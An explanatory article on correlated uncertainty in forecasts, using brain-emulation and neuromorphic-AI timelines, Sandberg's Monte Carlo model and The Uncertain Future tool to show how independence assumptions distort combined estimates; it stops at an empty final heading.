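# Correlated uncertainty in technology forecasts: brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and their hardware needs

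## Forecasts built from several uncertain inputs

Correlated uncertainty arises when a single piece of news would change a forecaster's estimates of more than one uncertain quantity. It matters for any forecast that combines estimates, because the result depends on how the uncertainties are related as well as on how large each one is. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, a guide for analysts who rely on expert judgement, says that uncertainties are "typically not isolated but interlinked" and that the links often have unexpected effects on a model's output. Analysts still often assume that their inputs are independent, since they can then estimate each input without also estimating the links between them. Forecasts of when engineers could copy a human brain into a computer illustrate the problem well, because they draw on fields as far apart as chip manufacture and microscopy.

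### Brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and neuromorphic chips

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, proposed scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They distinguished a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary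 holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of a brain emulation would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which those parts change state, but not a theory of how brains produce thought. They would still need some understanding of the brain, at least enough to know which data to collect and whether the model works.

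Neuromorphic AI is closely related to brain emulation. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanied a 2009 forecasting tool, uses the term for human-level AI that programmers make by copying features of the human brain into software, without needing to fully understand how the resulting program works. The aim is general intelligence, so the program need not resemble any particular person. In Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking of levels of success in brain emulation, it comes nearest to a "species generic" emulation, which has the human range of behaviour and learning. An individual emulation would also have to keep most of one person's memories and skills.

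Engineers now use the word "neuromorphic" mainly in a different sense. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) defines neuromorphic computing as a brain-inspired approach to designing hardware and algorithms that run artificial neural networks efficiently. Making a neuromorphic chip doesn't require scanning a brain. *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a chip that reads emotional states from EEG signals (electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the scalp) in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy that standard neural networks use. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes another, which stores data and computes in a single memory array. Its developers want to use it to model brain structures in real time, so a neuromorphic chip could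 also run neuromorphic AI in the other sense. That AI would be a program that uses the chip's computing power, and it could run on an ordinary supercomputer instead.

### Taking the question apart

Nobody can answer "when could a human brain be emulated?" by counting past cases. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the question with four conditions:

- computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain in sufficient detail;
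- some project has the money to buy that much computing power;
- a scanner can capture at least one human brain at the same level of detail;
- neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a model that runs.

Splitting a forecast into parts is useful mainly because the parts have different evidence. Chip makers improve computers for a mass market regardless of what happens in brain research, and forecasters can extrapolate from decades of price records. Progress in microscopy depends on research budgets and niche uses. Some tasks, such as automatically identifying cell types across a whole brain, have so few researchers and so little commercial backing that Sandberg and Bostrom rated them the hardest to forecast. An expert on one of these subjects can contribute an estimate even without a useful opinion about the others.

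The Uncertain Future gives two further reasons for building a date up from separate estimates. The date can serve as a check on a person's overall impression, since a wide gap between the two means that at least one of them is wrong. And two people whose forecasts are thirty years apart can find out which part they disagree about and discuss it. The Uncertain Future does not claim that the date built from parts is always better. An overall impression may rest on information that none of the separate estimates contains, such as how the parts depend on each other.

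### Putting it together again

Since every condition has to hold, emulation arrives when the last of them does. In Sandberg's model the budget goes into the hardware date, because a richer project can afford the necessary computing power sooner. That leaves three dates and a simple rule:

T(emulation) = the latest of T(hardware), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

If the hardware is ready in 2058, scanning in 2044 and neuroscience in 2067, the forecast date for brain emulation is 2067, and a faster microscope would not make it earlier.

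However, the forecaster has only a spread of possibilities for each date. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of inputs, computes the outcome of each set, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Throwing two dice ten thousand times to learn how often they add up to seven is a Monte Carlo simulation done by hand.

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. For each one, the program drew a level of detail for the emulation, which determined the computing power needed to run it, in operations per second. It also drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars and a future path for the price of computing, then calculated the first year in which the budget would buy enough computing power. Next, it drew a start year for serious scanning research and added separate delays for scanning and for neuroscience. In the model, emulation has a 50% chance of arriving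 before 2064 if it ever arrives.

Scanning and neuroscience share a start year in each scenario, so a late start delays both, and their dates tend to be late together. Sandberg accordingly described the inputs as "partially dependent". If the program had drawn a separate start year for each, it would have changed which scanning dates were paired with which neuroscience dates, but not the spread of either.

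### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distributions stayed the same, but the joint distribution changed. A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one quantity alone, such as one chance in six for each face of a die. A joint distribution gives the probabilities for combinations of values, such as a 20% chance that an emulation needs more than 10²⁰ operations per second *and* a scan that shows features smaller than 10 nanometres.

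Many of the marginal distributions in technology forecasts are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity has a normal distribution. This suits quantities that a forecaster knows only to within a few powers of ten. A best guess of 10¹⁸ operations per second with a standard deviation of two powers of ten puts about 68% of the probability between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. The Uncertain Future justified the choice on the grounds that multiplying many independent random factors produces a log-normal distribution. A hardware requirement looks like such a product, since it multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the operations per synapse, but the argument assumes that these factors are independent.

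Two quantities are independent if learning one would not change the probabilities for the other. The probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y)

A coin flip and a die roll are independent, so the probability of getting heads and a six is the product of their separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. When this product rule fails, the quantities are dependent. The dependence is positive if high values of both tend to occur together, as with people's heights and weights, and negative if high values of one tend to occur with low values of the other, as with outdoor temperature and heating bills.

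The marginal distributions can be calculated from the joint distribution by adding up the probabilities of the relevant combinations, but the marginals alone don't determine the joint distribution. For example, two coins can each have a 50% chance of landing heads whether their tosses are independent or always match.

### Two coins and one tosser

Two fair coins tossed independently each land heads with probability 0.5, so each of the four possible results has a probability of 0.25.

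Now suppose one person tosses both coins, favouring the same side each time and using a practised trick that gives a 90% chance of getting it on each toss. An onlooker considers heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. (The numbers come from an MIT OpenCourseWare probability lecture, in which the coin itself is biased.) The onlooker's probability of heads on any single toss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. The probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

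| Result | Two fair coins | One tosser, bias unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads on the first coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads on the second coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two rows are the marginals, which are identical in both columns. If an onlooker reported only those, readers could not tell that two heads are far more likely in one case than in the other.

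Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here the probability of two heads is 0.16 higher than it would be if the coins were independent. If the coins always matched, it would be 0.25 higher, so the correlation is 0.16 divided by 0.25, or 0.64. Independent quantities always have a correlation of zero, but quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other, because correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship.

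Real tossers have habits too, though milder ones. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 flips from 48 people for *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. The coins showed no preference for heads or tails, but they landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time, and the rate for individual people ran from 48.7% to 60.1%. Suppose an onlooker knows that one of the two people at the extremes is tossing, but cannot tell which. The probability of two same-side landings in a row is then 0.299, compared with 0.296 under independence, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The dependence is stronger when the possible habits are further apart, so treating quantities as independent does little harm when whatever they have in common varies little.

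### Whose dependence?

In the trick tosser example, the first toss changes the onlooker's opinion of the tosser but has no effect on the second toss. One head raises the onlooker's probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82. After ten heads in a row, the odds that the tosser favours heads are about 3.5 billion to one, and the probability of an eleventh head is almost exactly 0.9. A friend who knew from the start that the tosser favours heads would have said 0.9 every time, whatever had come before, so the tosses are independent for the friend but not for the onlooker.

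*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines two unknown quantities as independent for a given person if information about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. Dependence is thus a property of an expert's beliefs, and two experts who know different things can disagree about it without either being mistaken.

To check whether two inputs are dependent, a forecaster can imagine learning the true value of one and ask whether the estimate of the other would change. This is a better test than asking only whether one input influences the other. Influence can produce dependence. Sandberg and Bostrom noted, for example, that progress in three-dimensional microscopy makes image processing more useful, and vice versa. But a shared cause, an uncertain fact that affects several inputs, also makes them dependent, even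 if none of them influences another.

In forecasts of brain emulation and neuromorphic AI, the hardware and scanning requirements both depend on how finely a brain must be copied for the copy to work. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed this among the field's unresolved questions in 2025. The Uncertain Future observed that if the copy has to reproduce individual neurons, estimates of both requirements should be high, and if a much coarser copy is enough, both should be low. A forecaster who has judged each input well can still go wrong by sampling them independently. Too many of the scenarios will then combine a very high hardware requirement with an easy scan, or the reverse, and too few will have both inputs high or both low.

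## The Uncertain Future model and its assumption of independence

The Uncertain Future was a web application that used a person's beliefs about several technologies to calculate, for each year from 2010 to 2070, the probability that human-level AI would exist. At nearly every step it treated those beliefs as independent. Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov and Rolf Nelson developed it, mainly in the summer of 2008, at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The notes to the application's code also credit Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. The developers presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain in July 2009, and the institute announced its release that December.

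In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story about how AI would arrive. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, for example, gave ranges of dates without their probabilities. Psychologists had found that even experts become too confident in a scenario that is specific and easy to picture, so the builders of The Uncertain Future asked for probabilities instead. The tool could produce a forecast from experts' opinions or show users what their own opinions together implied. The builders compared this second use to the Socratic method.

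### What users entered

The questionnaire in The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* had four parts. Users said whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing disrupted research, how likely a nuclear war or other catastrophe was to interrupt the work, and how much enhancement of human intelligence might speed it up. Five answers determined the date of neuromorphic AI:

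- the probability that human-level AI is possible at all;
- when Moore's law will level off, which determines how much computing power a dollar buys in each year;
- the hardware requirement, in operations per second;
- the money that the best-funded project can spend on computers;
- the year in which people will understand the brain well enough to build neuromorphic AI.

The first answer was a single probability. For the others, the user shaped a curve on the screen by choosing a best guess and a spread around it.

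The last question covered both scanning the brain and understanding it. *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, a short guide for users, describes the answer first as the knowledge to code brain-like AI and then, a few lines later, as brain imaging technology. Someone who expected adequate scans by 2030 and adequate theories by 2060 had to combine the two into one date. The tool therefore had no separate scanning date for the hardware requirement to depend on, and users had to work out any link between scanning and understanding themselves.

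### From five answers to one probability

In *A5 Math*, which sets out the formulas, the builders multiply three probabilities:

P(neuromorphic AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough brain knowledge by t)

The probability that AI is possible is the same for every year, while the probabilities of having enough hardware and enough knowledge change with the date. If someone gives AI a 90% chance of being possible and expects a 60% chance of enough hardware and a 50% chance of enough knowledge by 2040, the chance of AI by 2040 is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. This calculation is equivalent to the "latest of" rule for dates, and it is correct only if hardware and knowledge are independent.

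For brain knowledge, the user's answer was a log-normal distribution over the number of years since 1950. A log-normal quantity can't fall below zero, so a distribution over dates needs a starting point, and the builders chose 1950 as roughly the beginning of serious AI work. If μ is the mean of the base-10 logarithm of that number of years and σ is its standard deviation, then

P(enough brain knowledge by t) = Φ((log₁₀(t − 1950) − μ) / σ)

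where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below z. A μ of 2 means 100 years after 1950, so it puts even odds on enough knowledge by 2050.

The hardware factor comes from a test with three uncertain quantities:

computing power per dollar × budget > hardware requirement

Dividing both sides by the budget gives a threshold that computing power per dollar has to exceed:

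computing power per dollar > hardware requirement ÷ budget

In the model, the budget and the requirement are unknown but constant over time. Both are log-normal, so dividing one by the other to get the threshold means subtracting their logarithms, which are normal. The logarithm of the threshold is therefore also normal. Its mean is the difference between the means of the two logarithms, and its variance is the sum of their variances, which is correct only if the budget and the requirement are uncorrelated.

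Computing power per dollar is the only part of the test that changes from year to year. It had been doubling roughly every 18 months since at least 1960, and the user said when this growth would level off. In the model, computing power per dollar approaches a ceiling gradually instead of growing at full speed until a set date. Every extra 18 months of growth doubles the ceiling, so a normal distribution for the end date becomes a log-normal distribution for the ceiling.

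### The preset answers

Few people have opinions on all these subjects, so the builders collected published claims, translated most of them into distributions, and added a button for loading each one. The labels name the people who made or reported the claims, but the numbers are the builders' interpretations.

The preset labelled "Bostrom" centres the hardware requirement on 10¹⁹·³ operations per second, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. The figure comes from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (with postscripts to March 2008). It is extrapolated from Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a small column of brain tissue containing 10,000 neurons and their ion channels. The preset labelled "Kurzweil" centres on 10¹⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Kurzweil started from attempts to reverse-engineer two brain regions, the auditory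 cortex and the cerebellum, and asked how much computing power would do the same job.

The two central figures differ by a factor of about 63,000. The middle 68% of the probability runs from 10¹⁶·³ to 10²²·³ for "Bostrom" and from 10¹³·⁵ to 10¹⁵·⁵ for "Kurzweil", so the ranges do not overlap. Much of the gap comes from the different levels of detail that the estimates assume.

The code stores the presets for brain knowledge as logarithms, such as 1.832 for "Markram". Converted back into calendar years, they look like this:

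| Preset | Claim behind it | Central year | Middle 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | Blue Brain's leader expected to model a whole human brain within ten years of 2008 | 2018 | 2006–2032 |
| Kurzweil | Brain scans will allow simulations with human-level intelligence by 2029 | 2029 | 2022–2037 |
| Modha | A team simulated a crude version of half a mouse brain at a tenth of its natural speed in 2007 | 2030 | 2023–2038 |
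| Horgan | The neurobiologist Steven Rose doubted that a computer could encode the brain's software | 2266 | 2213–2330 |

"Markram" and "Horgan" have the same standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, 0.08, which is a factor of 1.2 in years since 1950. That is about a dozen years either way for an early date and more than fifty for a late one. The scale also puts about a quarter of the probability in "Markram" before 2010, even though the model starts in that year. The builders took the claim behind "Horgan" to mean that nobody would ever get the software right. A distribution over dates can't represent "never", so they chose one so late that the probability of having enough knowledge by 2070 is less than one in ten million.

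Rose's reason for doubt was a suspicion that the brain computes at scales above and below the neuron, partly through genes and hormones. If so, a faithful model would also need far more computing power. A user who found Rose convincing should therefore have raised the hardware requirement too, but the "Horgan" button changed only the knowledge date.

The suggested budgets in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* range from $1 million or less, if funders ignore general intelligence, to $500 million, if governments come to value it as they valued the Human Genome Project. The intermediate figures are $10 million for a field that few neuroscientists take seriously and $30 million from a rich individual willing to gamble.

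### A hardware probability worked by hand

This example uses the year 2030 and the "Bostrom" preset for the hardware requirement. The other inputs are invented for illustration. The budget centres on 10⁷·⁵ dollars (about $32 million) and computing power per dollar on 10¹¹ operations per second, each with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The tool's own distribution for computing power per dollar is more complicated because it allows for the levelling off, but the comparison works in the same way.

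1. The logarithm of the threshold has a mean of 19.3 − 7.5 = 11.8, so a dollar has to buy about 10¹¹·⁸ operations per second.
2. Its standard deviation is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04.
3. Computing power per dollar falls short of the threshold by 0.8 powers of ten on average, since 11 − 11.8 = −0.8. The standard deviation of this gap is √(3² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 3.08.
4. The hardware is sufficient if the gap is above zero. Its mean is 0.8 / 3.08 = 0.26 standard deviations below zero, so the probability is Φ(−0.26), or about 40%.

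With the "Kurzweil" preset and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to 10⁷ operations per second per dollar and the probability rises to 99.9%.

The "Modha" preset gives a 50% chance that we will know enough about the brain by 2030. If the user also gives AI a 90% chance of being possible, the probability of neuromorphic AI by 2030 is 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 18% with the "Bostrom" hardware requirement and 45% with the "Kurzweil" one. Both calculations use the same estimate of when we will know enough, but a person who changed their mind so much about the hardware would usually have learned something about the brain that is also relevant to that estimate.

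### Adding the other route to AI

People might also build human-level AI from a theory of intelligence, without copying the brain. The model didn't split this route, called non-neuromorphic AI, into parts. Users entered a log-normal distribution for its date, with presets centred on years from 2020 to 2150.

If P is the probability of neuromorphic AI by a given year and Q is the probability of non-neuromorphic AI by the same year, the rule in *A6 Math* is

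P(human-level AI by year t) = P + Q − PQ

Adding P and Q double-counts the cases in which both routes succeed, so the rule subtracts them once. If the routes are independent, the probability that both succeed is PQ.

The two routes can't be fully independent if human-level AI may be impossible. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that it is possible and that, if it is, each route independently has a 50% chance of success by 2050. Each route then has a 40% chance, and the rule for independent events gives a 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But both routes fail if AI is impossible, so the correct figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 60%. The error is modest here, but it grows relative to the correct figure as the user becomes more doubtful that AI is possible.

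The tool's evidence also links the two routes. The Uncertain Future supported an early date for non-neuromorphic AI with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would be just as relevant to the hardware requirement of neuromorphic AI. Another claim on the same screen was that non-neuromorphic AI will probably come before neuromorphic AI, just as engineers built an aeroplane before they could build an artificial bird. That claim had no preset button. It describes a relationship between two dates, and the tool only let users describe each date separately.

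### Where the model assumes independence

After combining the two routes, the tool adjusts the result for human enhancement and for disasters. *A9 Math* describes how smarter researchers, whether from embryo selection or from other technologies, would bring AI forward. If they do ten extra years' worth of research by 2050, AI that would have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050. *A8 Math* covers nuclear war and other disasters that would set science back. In *A10 Math* the builders combine AI with disaster, again by the rule P + Q − PQ, to get the probability that one or the other has ended "business as usual". The assumption of independence enters at six places:

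| Step | Quantities the model takes to be independent |
|---|---|
| Hardware test | Computing power per dollar, budget and hardware requirement |
| Neuromorphic AI | Possibility in principle, enough hardware and enough brain knowledge |
| Human-level AI of any kind | The neuromorphic and non-neuromorphic routes |
| Human enhancement | Dates of cheap genome sequencing and of artificial eggs and sperm, take-up of embryo selection, its effect on research ability, and other enhancement |
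| Disasters | Nuclear war and all other disasters |
| End of business as usual | AI and disaster |

Some of these assumptions cause larger errors than others. Budget and hardware requirement could be correlated positively or negatively, since funders might pay more for a project that needs a bigger computer or might refuse to fund it. In the worked example, the probability of having enough hardware stays between 38% and 41% whatever the correlation, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the requirement. A link between budget and brain knowledge is easier to overlook. The tool's argument for a $10 million budget relies on the view of some neuroscientists that the mind is too mysterious to model. If they are right, knowledge of the brain will also come late.

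The model includes some dependence, but only between different years of the same quantity. For nuclear war, it draws a single number at the start for the world's "disaster-proneness" and keeps it until 2070. If the user has entered a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 for the logarithm of the disaster rate in some year, a proneness of 0.5 makes the value for that year 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. A world that is unusually prone to nuclear war in 2010 is therefore still unusually prone to it in 2070. This shared cause does not carry over to other disasters, which the model treats with the same mathematics but a separate draw.

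The take-up of embryo selection and its effect on research ability also each have their own "proneness", which stays fixed over time. *A9 Math* lists these as exceptions to the general rule that all the random variables are independent.

### What the builders conceded

The Uncertain Future's own FAQ lists the assumption of independence first among the model's main inaccuracies and states that "your uncertainty is not independent".

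Their main example was the level of detail, which affects both the hardware requirement and brain knowledge. This is harder to handle because, under the tool's definition of neuromorphic AI, users should assume whatever level of detail they find most plausible. A user who settles on individual neurons, for example, can give two consistent answers, but both distributions will be too narrow because they leave out the chance that neurons are the wrong level. A user who allows for several levels in each answer gets suitably wide distributions, but the tool then combines them independently, as if the right level could be coarse for the hardware and fine for the brain knowledge. The second problem is more likely with the "Bostrom" preset, whose middle range spans six powers of ten.

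The builders also noted that users who suspect they are too optimistic about technology in general have reason to think many of their estimates are wrong in the same direction. Elsewhere in the FAQ, they advised people to widen their distributions, because most of us are overconfident. Wider distributions better reflect the uncertainty in each estimate, but they don't connect the estimates to one another.

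An unknown general rate of progress in society might also affect every technology at once. Chips, microscopes and neuroscience could then all advance faster than the user expects, or all advance more slowly. The builders concluded that, for both of these reasons, their model gave too little probability to very early outcomes and to long stagnation.

They also mentioned that, in the model, intelligence enhancement speeds up AI research but doesn't affect the risk of disaster or progress in enhancement itself. In reality, researchers who can build AI sooner might also build dangerous weapons sooner, so the final step shouldn't treat AI and disaster as unrelated.

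### The case for the design

Rayhawk and colleagues described the parts of the questionnaire as "relatively independent components". Their examples were how long Moore's law will continue, how much computation a model of the brain needs, and whether a nuclear war will happen. The description is fair for these three, because news about chip manufacture is weak evidence about how neurons work, and neither has much to do with diplomacy. The description fits the hardware requirement and brain knowledge much less well. The questionnaire only requires that a person can consider those two questions one at a time, but the product rule also requires them to be independent.

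Asking separate questions still had practical advantages besides helping people find out where they disagree. In the builders' example, a user named Bob knows nothing about nuclear risk, so he can adopt the experts' estimate for it and enter his own views only on subjects he knows well. Separate questions also made people consider possibilities, such as nuclear war, that they would otherwise have left out when thinking about the future.

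The builders reported that, for many users, the future they had thought of as the main one had only a minority of the total probability. Part of that effect is real, since several likely things can easily fail to happen together, but part may come from the assumption of independence. If a story needs five things to go as expected and each has a 70% chance, the whole story has a 17% chance if the five are independent, but a 70% chance if the same unknown fact decides them all. Using the tool could therefore persuade people to take other futures seriously, but its results didn't show how much probability their own story had really lost.

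The other defence of assuming independence was simplicity. When users asked for more freedom in shaping their curves, the builders replied in the FAQ that "the world doesn't fit into a web app". The same reply applies to correlations, at least if users have to enter them pair by pair. The questionnaire asked for distributions of about a dozen quantities, and twelve quantities form 66 pairs. Few visitors would have had the patience to enter 66 correlations, or known what most of them should be. A single question about the general rate of progress would have been much less work, and the builders had already used the necessary mathematics to model disaster-proneness.

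The underlying method did not require independence either. Rayhawk and colleagues used Bayes nets, which are diagrams showing which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached to the links. They fixed one diagram in advance and let users change only the numbers. They called the result an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to build a platform where other people could add variables and connections.

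Rayhawk later described the software as mostly a conceptual demonstration, and thought a better guide to forecasting would make more direct use of historical data and of uncertainty about "constant underlying factors". The most important addition would be equations for economic and technological growth that separate uncertainty about where a technology stands at a given moment from uncertainty about the fixed quantities that govern its course, such as a long-run rate of improvement. Random yearly changes partly cancel out over several decades, but the effect of an error in the long-run rate accumulates. If several technologies depend on the same rate, the error shifts all their forecast dates in the same direction.

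## How the required level of brain detail links hardware, scanning and understanding

A finer level of detail mostly raises the hardware requirement and makes the scan harder. It also changes how much neuroscientists have to understand, possibly reducing it.

### Scale separation

A system has scale separation if its large-scale behaviour does not depend on details at much smaller or faster scales. The electric currents in a computer always fluctuate slightly, but a model that tracks only ones and zeros still predicts what the computer will do. Sandberg and Bostrom also gave the example of a laser, whose light physicists can model without following each atom inside it. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because its small eddies affect the large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too.

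Brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning a level somewhere between single atoms and whole regions below which a model can ignore the details. That level might be the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, if a simple rule for how strongly each synapse responds can replace all the chemistry behind the response. Alternatively, a model might need to record how much of a substance each cell contains, but not where each molecule is. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it less likely that a model could ignore individual neurons and simulate only minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex.

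Experimenters have changed an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. This is some evidence against very coarse models, which average over large groups of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model has to include the chemistry inside each one. Because brains are noisy, a good emulation only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done with different noise, rather than predict everything it would do.

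Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding the right level of detail by emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at several levels and comparing each model with the real tissue. If a model preserves the functions that matter, it is detailed enough for that tissue, and a coarser one might be too.

### The eleven levels

John Fiala, one of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, proposed a scale of brain detail that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for their roadmap. The scale has eleven levels, and higher numbers mean finer detail. Models at levels 1 to 3 represent high-level information processing, the connections between brain regions, and the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. Level 4 adds the timing of each neuron's firing, and levels 5 to 9 add more and more of the cell's electrical and chemical workings. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

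Each level has a characteristic size and a characteristic speed. The size determines what a scan must show, and the speed determines how often a computer must update the model. These are the roadmap's estimates for one human brain running in real time:

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (operations per second) | Imaging resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
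| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | None stated |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | None stated |
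| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | None stated |

Each processing figure is the number of quantities in the model multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, the model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update. Ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so the computer has to update each compartment 10,000 times a second, which gives 10²² operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom described the estimates as "quite debatable". Their factors for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in their table, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gap between levels 4 and 5.

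The level of detail affects processing needs much more than memory needs. Going from level 4 to level 5 takes only 25% more memory but 10,000 times as much processing. Between levels 4 and 9, memory grows by a factor of about 100,000 and processing by a factor of a trillion.

### What the workshop expected

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6 and a scan at 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Such a scan would mean cutting the brain into slices 50 nanometres thick and photographing each slice with pixels 5 nanometres wide. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so much larger pixels would make them hard to trace.

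Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9, although later ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything neurons compute would probably take level 6 or finer. Sandberg and Bostrom thanked thirteen participants in all, so the poll shows what a few well-informed people believed in 2007 and is not strong evidence about the brain.

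Even this consensus leaves the hardware requirement very uncertain. If a forecaster gives levels 4, 5 and 6 equal probability, the choice of level alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.9 powers of ten. The "Bostrom" preset in The Uncertain Future had a standard deviation of three powers of ten for all sources of uncertainty together. Uncertainty about which level of brain detail is needed could therefore account for nearly all of a spread that wide, and it also affects the scanning requirements.

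### One discovery, two estimates

If a forecaster expects to need level 4, but experiments then show that level 3, the average activity of groups of neurons, is enough, the hardware requirement falls from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. The scan may become easier too, because it no longer has to follow every fibre. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that researchers would soon be able to map the connections between minicolumns. One of the two instruments they named was a light microscope with a resolution of about 0.3 micrometres in slices half a micrometre thick. At that resolution, a brain image has about 36,000 times fewer pixels than at 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

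Now suppose that experiments instead show that a synapse's behaviour depends on how its proteins have joined together. Emulation would then need level 8 detail, which raises the hardware requirement to 10²⁷ operations per second and means the scanner has to identify proteins as well as trace fibres. Either discovery would give the forecaster a reason to revise the hardware date and the scanning date in the same direction, even though it is about biology and doesn't change what a chip or a microscope can do.

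### Where the link is loose

The link between scanning and hardware requirements is weakest among the levels that the workshop thought most likely. Levels 4 to 6 need the same imaging resolution, but level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the progress of supercomputers and projected that a million dollars would buy enough processing for level 4 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2044. Using the slower trend for ordinary computers, they projected 2042 and 2087. On these trends, a forecaster who switches from level 4 to level 6 should expect the hardware 25 to 45 years later, but can keep the same estimate of the required imaging resolution.

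A scan has to provide more than resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom believed that microscopes could already see finely enough for level 5 and anything coarser. For finer levels, they thought sharper images would help relatively little, because the scanner would have to map proteins and perhaps other molecules. The poll gave level 6 the same resolution as level 4, but level 6 also requires the concentrations of the chemicals inside a neuron, which a picture of its shape doesn't show.

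Coarser models can need chemical information too. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack working AMPA receptors, but they look the same as active synapses in an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested detecting the receptors with array tomography. In this method, a technician stains thin slices of tissue with antibodies that stick to a particular protein, photographs them, washes off the stain and repeats this for another protein. The same slices then go into an electron microscope, which shows their fine structure.

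According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopes still reveal little about receptors and ion channels, and expansion microscopy is a promising alternative. It swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves labels that show where particular molecules are. Switching from electron to expansion microscopy could change the scanning date by many years without changing the required resolution. Forecasters who specify only a scan's resolution will therefore miss part of how scanning depends on the required level of brain detail.

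Some discoveries would also affect computing requirements much more than scanning requirements, or the reverse. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, turned out to process information in fine detail, an emulation would need at least ten times as much memory, by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. Scanning would change little, because the microscope would be imaging the glia anyway. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, could have the opposite effect. Microscopists recognise them partly by a gap of only 2 nanometres between the two cell membranes. Finding them all might require pixels smaller than 5 nanometres, but simulating them would add little computation.

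Experts still disagree about such details. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. He pointed out that no good models existed of what glia compute. Another speaker, David Dalrymple, thought electron microscopy with standard stains would not work. He favoured expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies to study synapse receptors.

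### A three-level example

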